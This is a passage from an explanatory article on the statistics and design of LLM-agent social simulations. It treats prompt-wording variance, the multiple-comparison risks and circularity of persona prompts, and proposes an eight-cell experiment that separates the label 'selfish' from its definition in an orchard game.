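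Clark described this problem in 1973 as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers commit it when they test a few words or sentences and draw conclusions about language in general, as if those were the only ones that existed. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies the idea to tests of language models, and *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) raises the same objection to experiments that use photographs of a few people to represent whole groups. By the same reasoning, an experiment that tests one definition of selfishness doesn't show what other definitions would do.

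### A standard error that includes wording

Suppose researchers compare labels with definitions. They write *k* versions of each and run every version *n* times. Let τ be the spread (standard deviation) between the long-run averages of different wordings, and σ the spread between runs with the same wording, which combines sampling and the course of the game. If the wordings are independent of each other, the variance of the difference between the two conditions is

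2(τ²/k + σ²/(kn)).

The first term is the chance variation from the choice of wordings, which shrinks only when researchers add wordings. The second is the chance variation between runs, which shrinks as the total number of runs, *kn*, grows. The 2 is there because both conditions contribute variation. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical size of a difference that arises by chance.

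As an invented example, let τ be 4 attacks per game and σ be 6.

| Design for each condition | Variance of the difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, ten runs | 2(16 + 3.6) = 39.2 | 6.3 |
| The same, but the analysis ignores wording | 2 × 3.6 = 7.2 | 2.7 |
| Five wordings, two runs each | 2(3.2 + 3.6) = 13.6 | 3.7 |
| Ten wordings, one run each | 2(1.6 + 3.6) = 10.4 | 3.2 |
| One wording, a thousand runs | 2(16 + 0.036) = 32.1 | 5.7 |

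A common rule of thumb is to take a difference seriously if it is at least twice its standard error. Suppose agents with a definition made six fewer attacks per game. An analysis that ignores wording would count this as significant, because the standard error would be 2.7. Including the variation between wordings raises the standard error to 6.3, which is larger than the difference itself. Even a thousand runs with the same wordings would barely reduce it, but spreading the same ten runs over five wordings would reduce it to 3.7. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) varies the wording in a simple way, by randomly assigning one of three equivalent prompts to each run.

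If researchers only want to know whether these two exact texts lead to different numbers of attacks, 2.7 is the right figure, because the spread between wordings is irrelevant. For the claim that definitions in general reduce attacks, 2.7 is too small and they need 6.3. Researchers who used only one wording can't calculate 6.3, because they can't estimate τ from a single wording.

The formula may overstate the uncertainty in the orchard result. Both selfish groups received the same instruction to be selfish, so any oddity in that sentence affected both and partly cancels out, leaving mainly the choice of definition. The formula also treats wordings as a random sample from all those that fit, whereas researchers write the ones that occur to them, and five near-copies of one sentence wouldn't reveal much about τ. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, makes the same point about sampling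 in its criticism of earlier advice on study materials, which gives little guidance on how to select them.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a more general version of the formula, which adds terms for test items and for the models that grade answers. In two applications, on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. The example falls within that range, since 2.7 is 57% smaller than 6.3.

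But in Messing's safety data, prompt wording on its own contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, and most of the rest came from disagreement between the grading models. So τ can be negligible, and researchers have to measure it. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) does this by repeating a question ten times with the same wording, then asking it in 30 different wordings at temperature zero. A small pilot like this would show whether a τ of 4 attacks is realistic for the orchard.

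### "Knows about", "is aware of" and "learns"

Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, tested small wording changes in a simulation of a fictional virus spreading through a town of 100 agents, two of whom start out infected. Each day, for up to 50 days, the model receives each agent's age, traits and health, along with the share of the town newly infected, and decides whether the agent should stay at home. An agent that goes out meets five others.

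In the original prompt, the agent "knows about" the virus. The researchers replaced this with "is aware of", which means nearly the same thing, and in another test replaced "knows" with "learns", which suggests the news is fresh. They ran each version five times. The table shows how the share of agents going out changed on days with the same level of new infections.

| Change to the prompt | Change in the share going out | Statistically significant? |
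|---|---|---|
| "knows about" to "is aware of" | −0.015 | No |
| "knows" to "learns" | −0.10 | Yes |
| Agent works despite having enough savings | +0.09 | Yes |

With "learns", about 10 in every 100 agents therefore stayed home who would otherwise have gone out. A second analysis allowed this effect to grow with the number of infections. In that analysis, "learns" reduced the share of agents going out by 0.07 plus 1.80 times the share of the town newly infected. On a day when 2% of the town fell ill, the reduction was 0.07 + 0.036, or about 11 agents in 100. Both parts of the effect were statistically significant for "learns", while neither was for "is aware of".

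Behaviour changed with the meaning and hardly at all with a synonym, as one would hope. This is consistent with the idea that a definition affects agents through what it adds to a label. But the statistics are less certain than they look. The analysis of "learns" has 381 data points from only ten epidemics, so it seems to count each day as a data point. Infections on one day depend on who went out the day before, so treating the days as independent makes the standard errors too small. Comparing five epidemics with the other five might still show an effect, but with less confidence.

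The model is probably an old one, because Williams and Hosseinichimeh name it only as ChatGPT and give costs as of June 2023, although they posted the article in August 2026. They acknowledge that the results may apply only to that version. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) used a DeepSeek model and reproduced the basic pattern of the original simulation, in which agents stay at home more when they have symptoms or when infections rise, and the effect of infections levels off. That supports the simulation in general but doesn't show how a newer model would respond to "learns".

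### No significant difference, or no difference?

Williams and Hosseinichimeh conclude that synonymous prompts make a negligible difference. A non-significant result from five runs can't establish this, because five runs may be too few to detect an effect.

To show that two wordings are equivalent, researchers decide what difference is too small to matter, say 5 percentage points. They then calculate the range of effects that fit the data and check whether the whole range lies between −5 and +5. The estimate for "is aware of" is −1.5 points, and with five runs per condition, a 95% range extends about 2.3 standard errors on either side of it. The published results don't include standard errors, so the ones below are invented.

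- With a standard error of 1 point, the range is −3.8 to +0.8. The wordings are equivalent for practical purposes.
- With a standard error of 4 points, the range is −10.7 to +7.7. This includes no effect at all, but also an effect as large as the one for "learns".

Both results would appear in a table as "not significant". If the original analysis made the standard errors too small by counting days, correcting it would widen the range for "is aware of". That result would still be non-significant, but the case for equivalence would be weaker.

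Concluding that "learns" differs from "is aware of" requires a direct test of the 8.5-point difference between them. It isn't enough that one result is significant and the other isn't. As the researchers point out, one close pair of synonyms is also weak evidence about synonyms in general.

### One run of a new story

A check on wording can rest on even less evidence. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and could contribute any number of them to a common pool, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. Agents could also choose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. Llama 3.3 70B contributed nearly everything, while OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, kept most of its tokens.

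To check that their results didn't depend on the wording, the researchers rewrote the rules as a story about a community project. They ran each model once with the story and compared that run with the average of five original runs. Llama's contributions hardly changed, from 18.71 to 18.79 tokens. o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer in 69.3% of its decisions with the original wording, but in 45.7% with the story. The researchers still write that the story "did not significantly alter the core behaviors".

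That is a fair description of the ranking, since o1-mini remained much less cooperative than Llama. But a fall of nearly 24 percentage points is large, and one run isn't enough to tell whether the story caused it, even with 105 decisions, because they all belong to one shared history. Among the study's other single runs, five changed the rules but gave each agent at least 20 tokens, and o1-mini's share in those was between 67% and 91%. The 46% here is well below that range. This rough comparison makes a real effect of the story more plausible than the researchers suggest.

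The new story isn't a pure rewording either. Agents read that their success depends on how well their group "collaborates", and that the group with punishments is "accountable". Both words could encourage cooperation, so a difference in results wouldn't necessarily be due to chance.

More runs are practical in many simulations. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticises reliance on single runs and uses 30 runs of a simulated online forum with identical settings. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) also uses 30 runs per condition and treats each run as one observation.

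### Many outcomes, one surprise

The more outcomes a study compares, the more likely it is to find a significant difference by chance. Suppose the definition of selfishness had no effect, and researchers compared the two selfish groups on attacks, exploration, reward and depletion of the trees. Each comparison would have a 5% chance of being significant by accident. If the four were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Five descriptions of the agents' character can be paired in ten ways, so four outcomes allow 40 comparisons. If none of the descriptions had any effect, about two of those comparisons would be significant by accident.

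The outcomes in the orchard aren't independent, because an agent that doesn't attack on a turn can explore instead. Fewer attacks and more exploration may therefore look like two findings that support each other, even if the same chance variation produced both.

Researchers can correct for the number of comparisons. Under the commonly used Holm method, the smallest of four *p*-values has to be below 0.05/4, or 0.0125, the next below 0.05/3, and so on until one fails. They can also check whether there are more significant results than chance would produce. When Zheng and colleagues ran ten comparisons across other models, they expected half a false positive on average and found five significant effects, all in the same direction.

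Neither safeguard works well for a surprising pattern that researchers notice only after looking at the data, because nobody can count all the other patterns that would have seemed just as surprising. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that this problem is worse with language models, because data are so easy to collect that researchers can keep trying prompts and settings until they find a pattern. The best way to find out whether the gap in attacks between the selfish groups was due to chance is to run new games, with attacks named beforehand as the main outcome.

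## How can an experiment separate a trait from its wording?

In the orchard study, the agents who received the definition of selfishness explored more. If that definition said that a selfish agent searches the map for apples, the result would show only that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 follow instructions. It would be circular to write a behaviour into the prompt and then count it as evidence about the trait. The risk is real, since Mosquera and colleagues describe their definition as the behaviour to expect from a selfish agent in that game.

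If the prompt doesn't define selfishness, the experiment measures the model's stereotype of selfish people rather than selfishness alone. An agent told only "You are selfish" acts on whatever the model associates with the word, which may include hostility or pettiness.

### Obedience or stereotype

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a critique of social simulations with language models, proposes a test for circularity. If the simulation would still run without a particular sentence in the prompt, but the reported behaviour would probably disappear, that sentence was steering the agents.

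The critique applies this test to a simulation of fake news in which the prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. On average, 56% of agents believed the false story with the instruction and 33% believed it without. Removing the instruction therefore lowered belief, but more than half of it remained. Agents that received the instruction also repeated it word for word in their reasoning. Researchers could check the orchard agents' logs to see whether those agents also cited the definition when they chose to explore.

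The orchard study has in effect already run this test. Without the definition, the game still works but the agents no longer do the extra exploration, so that exploration came from the definition and not from the word "selfish".

*The PIMMUR Principles* accepts selfish agents when the question is how selfish individuals behave in a game, but not when the question is how agents behave in general. This distinction doesn't settle how much the prompt may specify. A prompt can state the trait and leave the model to work out what to do, as in "You care only about your own reward", or it can state the action itself, as in "You search for apples".

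In the same critique, six recent models reviewed the prompts of 576 simulations and flagged 50.6% of them for unnecessary steering. This figure is probably too high for studies of personality, because the models agreed only moderately with human reviewers and tended to flag personality descriptions that the humans considered legitimate.

Labels and definitions can both be useful, but they support different claims.

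| Text in the prompt | What a change in behaviour can show |
|---|---|
| Trait label | How this model interprets the word in this world |
| Dispositional definition | How the model turns a motive into actions |
| Behavioural definition, measured by acts it mentions | Whether the model follows the instruction |
| Behavioural definition, measured by acts it doesn't mention | Whether the model infers something broader from the instruction |

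If the orchard definition was about gathering apples, the drop in attacks is therefore more informative than the rise in exploration. But if it also told agents not to waste time fighting, both results could come from agents just following instructions.

### Asking the agent is not enough

A manipulation check tests separately whether a prompt produced the intended trait. The easiest check is a personality questionnaire, but an agent that has just read "You are kind" can agree that it is kind by repeating its prompt.

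In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared questionnaire answers with behaviour in 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They gave the models an agreeable persona, had them fill in a questionnaire, and tested whether the models changed their answers to moral dilemmas after a user disagreed. They then calculated how well each measure revealed whether a model had the persona.

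When a model's agreeableness score was one standard deviation higher, the odds that it had the persona were about 52 times as high. For a one standard deviation increase in giving in to the user, the odds were only 1.03 times as high, so this behaviour was almost useless for telling whether a model had the persona. A self-control persona likewise changed the questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on risk-taking in a card game.

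The dilemmas may be a poor test of agreeableness, because a kind person can keep a moral opinion when someone objects. Personas do affect behaviour in other experiments, such as the dictator games of Phelps and Russell. The dilemma result still shows that a questionnaire can't replace a test of behaviour.

### Do agents act on what they say about themselves?

Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, tested whether agents' conversations match their own survey answers. They gave each agent a background, such as age, region and education, and gave some an opinion as well. Each agent then took a survey alone, rating a statement such as "Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi" from 1 to 5 and answering nine yes-or-no questions about how easily others influence it.

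Next, pairs of agents discussed the statement, and another model scored their agreement from 1 to 5. Mooney and colleagues ran the experiment with nine small open models and compared the scores with six predictions from research on people.

| Prediction | Models that passed, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Agents with more similar opinions agree more | 5 |
| More open pairs agree more | 7 |
| Telling both agents to take a strong stance raises agreement if they share an opinion and lowers it if they are opposed | 1 |
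| Agents that share a strong dislike agree more than agents with different opinions | 0 |
| The topic makes no difference if two agents hold the same opinion | 0 |
| Strongly opposed agents agree least when they are least open | 1 |

Most models passed the two simple tests, but almost none passed the others. In Gemma 3 12B, for example, average agreement fell from 3.76 for pairs with the same opinion to 1.90 for pairs at opposite ends of the scale. Yet telling opposed agents to take a strong stance raised their agreement by 0.20 points instead of lowering it.

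Some of the failures may come from the measurements. In one printed conversation, both agents prefer autumn to spring, yet the judging model gave them 2 out of 5 for agreement. Two agents that both opposed immigration got a 2 followed by 1s. The judge seems to have scored whether the agents agreed with the opening statement rather than with each other, which would make any shared dislike look like disagreement. The openness score has a similar flaw because it counts every "yes" as openness, including a "yes" to standing firm against strong opposition.

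The approach is still useful for selfishness, because a broad trend is easy to reproduce, while a more specific prediction is a harder test. "Selfish agents take more apples" is a broad prediction. A more specific one is that selfish agents attack only when they gain from it. Researchers could run the orchard game twice, once with no penalty for attacking and once with a penalty of several apples per attack. Self-interested agents should attack much less in the second version, while agents playing a hostile character might keep attacking.

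### One personality in four conversations

In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026), agents with the same personality prompts had four kinds of conversation: small talk, a dispute over a refund, a decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and a talk with someone in distress. Each prompt set one of the Big Five traits high or low. Each agent's partner had no assigned personality.

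The table shows how often the agents reached an agreement in the two tasks that called for one.

| Trait | Refund dispute: high | Refund dispute: low | Artworks: high | Artworks: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 20% | 0% | 90% | 70% |
| Extraversion | 10% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Neuroticism | 0% | 10% | 90% | 30% |

Disagreeable agents settled far more often over the artworks than agreeable agents did over the refund. An observer who saw only one task could easily misjudge the personality, so every task needs its own comparison group. The published rates don't include pairs in which neither agent had a personality, so we can't tell from them whether the high or the low version of a trait changed how often agents settled.

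Every rate is a multiple of 10%, which is consistent with ten conversations per condition. If so, each of the two gaps for agreeableness is a difference of two conversations, and gaps at least that large would occur by chance about half the time.

The concessions are more convincing. Agreeable buyers had given up over 40% of their refund by the end of the dispute, and disagreeable ones less than 10%. For the artworks, the researchers added up how many places each of five items had moved in the agent's ranking. The partner started with the reverse order, so an agent that fully adopted it would score 12. Agreeable agents scored about 6 or 7, while disagreeable ones stayed below 3. Agreeableness evidently affected behaviour in two quite different situations.

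However, the study's manipulation check is partly circular. The prompt describes disagreeable agents with words such as "critical", "harsh" and "hostile", and a judging model rated each conversation on a scale whose lowest level of agreeableness is "harsh, critical". A low rating therefore shows mainly that the agent acted out the words in its prompt. Han, Kwon and Gratch also used a separately trained personality classifier, which doesn't depend on those descriptions in the same way. By that measure, the differences were smaller in the refund dispute and the artworks task than in small talk.

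### Taking the definition out of the orchard

A better check for the orchard agents would use a situation that their definition doesn't mention. The dictator game is convenient because it takes one decision and the selfish answer is to give nothing. Researchers would give the agent the same personality text and ask it to divide $100 between itself and another player.

An agent told to take every apple it can reach has no instructions about money. If it also keeps the $100, the model has probably inferred a selfish character from the behaviour. If it shares as generously as an agent with no personality text, the definition probably works only as a rule about apples.

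This transfer test works only if the prompt leaves out the word "selfish". Otherwise, an agent might keep the money because of the label rather than the definition. The test should also run in a separate session, because a question about sharing money could change how the agent plays afterwards.

### Eight versions of the prompt

No published orchard experiment varies the label and the definition independently. Such an experiment would test four kinds of added text, each with and without the word "selfish". The examples below are invented, and the three sentences have the same number of words.

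| Added text | Example |
|---|---|
| None | – |
| Dispositional definition | "You care only about your own reward, and the rewards of others do not matter to you." |
| Behavioural definition | "You take every apple you can reach, and you search for more when none is in view." |
| Irrelevant text | "You have brown hair and light green eyes, and your birthday is in the middle of March." |

Each text appears once on its own and once after "You are selfish." This gives eight versions, or cells. The 2024 study covered at most three of them: no text, the word alone, and the word with a behavioural definition.

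The experiment includes irrelevant text because an extra sentence can change behaviour whatever it says. The added sentences don't begin with "Selfish means" because they must be identical with and without the label. A small follow-up could test whether explicitly calling the sentence a definition changes behaviour.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| "Selfish" alone and no text | The model's reading of the bare word |
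| "Selfish" with irrelevant text and "selfish" alone | The effect of adding any text |
| Dispositional definition alone and irrelevant text alone | The effect of a selfish motive without the word |
| Behavioural definition alone and irrelevant text alone | Obedience to the listed acts |
| "Selfish" with a behavioural definition and the definition alone | What the word adds once the acts are specified |
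| "Selfish" with a behavioural definition and "selfish" with a dispositional one | The effect of listing acts instead of naming a motive |

One further calculation shows whether the definition changes the meaning of the word or works independently of it. Let A be the attack rate in a cell:

I = (A for "selfish" with definition − A for "selfish" with irrelevant text) − (A for definition alone − A for irrelevant text alone)

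If I is zero, the definition has the same effect with or without the word. If I is negative, the definition reduces attacks more when the word is present. The next table shows two invented sets of results, in attacks per encounter.

| Cell | Definition works by itself | Definition works only through the word |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text alone | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "Selfish" with irrelevant text | 0.30 | 0.30 |
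| Behavioural definition alone | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| "Selfish" with behavioural definition | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| **I** | **0** | **−0.18** |

Among agents told to be selfish, attacks fall from 0.30 to 0.12 in both columns. A study that always includes the word therefore can't show whether the agents are following an instruction and calling them selfish makes no difference, or whether the model interprets the word differently once it has the definition.

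Researchers would need to keep the definitions neutral in tone, because harsh adjectives changed some agents' behaviour more than a neutral paraphrase did. They could ask people to rate how disapproving each definition sounds and to judge whether it describes selfishness.

Experiments could usefully add a reversed definition. *The PIMMUR Principles* did something similar by telling agents to favour claims that contradict their views. In the orchard, the text could describe a selfish agent as one that stays at its own tree. If agents given this definition explored less than agents given only the label, they would be following the text, since the trait has the same name in both cases.

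### Rates instead of totals

The experiment should have two main outcomes:

- Attacks per encounter: the number of times agents choose to attack, divided by the number of turns on which they can see another agent.
- Exploration per turn: the number of times agents choose to explore, divided by the number of turns on which they can act.

Totals would reflect both how willing an agent is to attack and how often it has the opportunity, and they would depend on the length of the game. An agent hit by the beam can't act for a while, so the second denominator should exclude the turns it misses.

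For each game, researchers should divide the three agents' total attacks by their total encounters. Averaging the agents' separate attack rates would give an agent with one encounter as much weight as one with fifty. The attack rate is undefined in games with no encounters. Leaving out these games would remove the ones in which the agents spread out most, so researchers should also report the number of encounters per turn.

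The agents might also recognise the experiment. The models that reviewed prompts for *The PIMMUR Principles* had to guess what each simulation was testing, and at least half of them recognised nearly nine in ten of the simulations about public goods and shared resources. All eight cells use the same orchard, so recognition alone wouldn't create a difference between them, but a sentence about caring only for one's own reward could make the dilemma easier to recognise than one about brown hair. Giving each prompt to a fresh copy of the model and asking what the experiment is about would show whether this happens.

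### What it would cost

Five wordings per cell and ten runs per wording give 8 × 5 × 10 = 400 runs across the eight cells. These would cost about $3,600 at the roughly $9 per run that Mosquera and colleagues reported in 2024. The cell with no text can have only one wording, so it needs only ten runs, which brings the minimum to 360 runs, or about $3,240.

Each added sentence should have the same five versions with and without the label, so that any oddity in a version affects both conditions. Ten versions with five runs each would take the same total number of runs and give a more precise answer about definitions in general.

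Time could be a bigger obstacle than money. The two selfish conditions averaged about 173 minutes per run, so 400 runs would take 48 days one after another. Running ten at once would reduce that to about five days, if the provider allows it. Newer models would change both figures.

The single-tree version would be a much cheaper pilot for measuring the attack rate, since 400 runs would cost about $330 and take less than four days if run one after another. It would reveal little about exploration because there is almost nowhere to explore. The dictator game adds almost nothing to the cost because each check takes a single request.

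### What the researchers should publish

To judge whether a result is circular, readers must compare the behaviour with the exact words the agents read, so the report should print every prompt in full, including all the personality texts, and not just a template with empty slots. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) also recommends explaining how researchers arrived at the final prompt, what they changed and how those changes affected the output. Readers need to know, for example, if a team tried six definitions and kept the one with the most striking effect.

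Researchers also need to give exact model names. Mosquera and colleagues give theirs only as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but companies change or withdraw the models behind such general names. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) says researchers should report the specific version, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview", the settings, and the date and time of each run. It also says they should keep the model's raw answers, before any program extracts an action from them. In the orchard, those answers would show whether an agent chose to explore or gave an invalid reply that the program turned into something else.

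The action logs should record what each agent could see on every turn, what it chose and what happened. Researchers can't calculate attacks per encounter without knowing what was visible. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes GUIDE-LLM, a reporting checklist for behavioural research on which researchers make separate entries when different models do different jobs. This would suit the orchard agents, whose plans and actions came from two models.

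Researchers should fix the outcomes before the first run and register them publicly. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) lists what such a registration has to contain:

- the prompts and the settings that control sampling
- the rules for reading the model's answers and for discarding invalid ones
- the outcome as a formula
- the models that qualify, and how the researchers will choose among them

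The paper also proposes running the final test on a model that doesn't exist yet when the researchers register their plan. This prevents them from tuning their prompts to get the result they want from that model. Results tuned this way on an older model often fail to carry over to a new one. For the orchard, a team could develop its definitions on current models, register the eight cells and the formula for I, and then run the test on the next model released.

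Researchers sometimes have to change a plan after registering it. *The PIMMUR Principles* lists five changes to its registered plan and explains the reason for each one and its impact. An orchard team that had to drop a wording or replace a withdrawn model could do the same.
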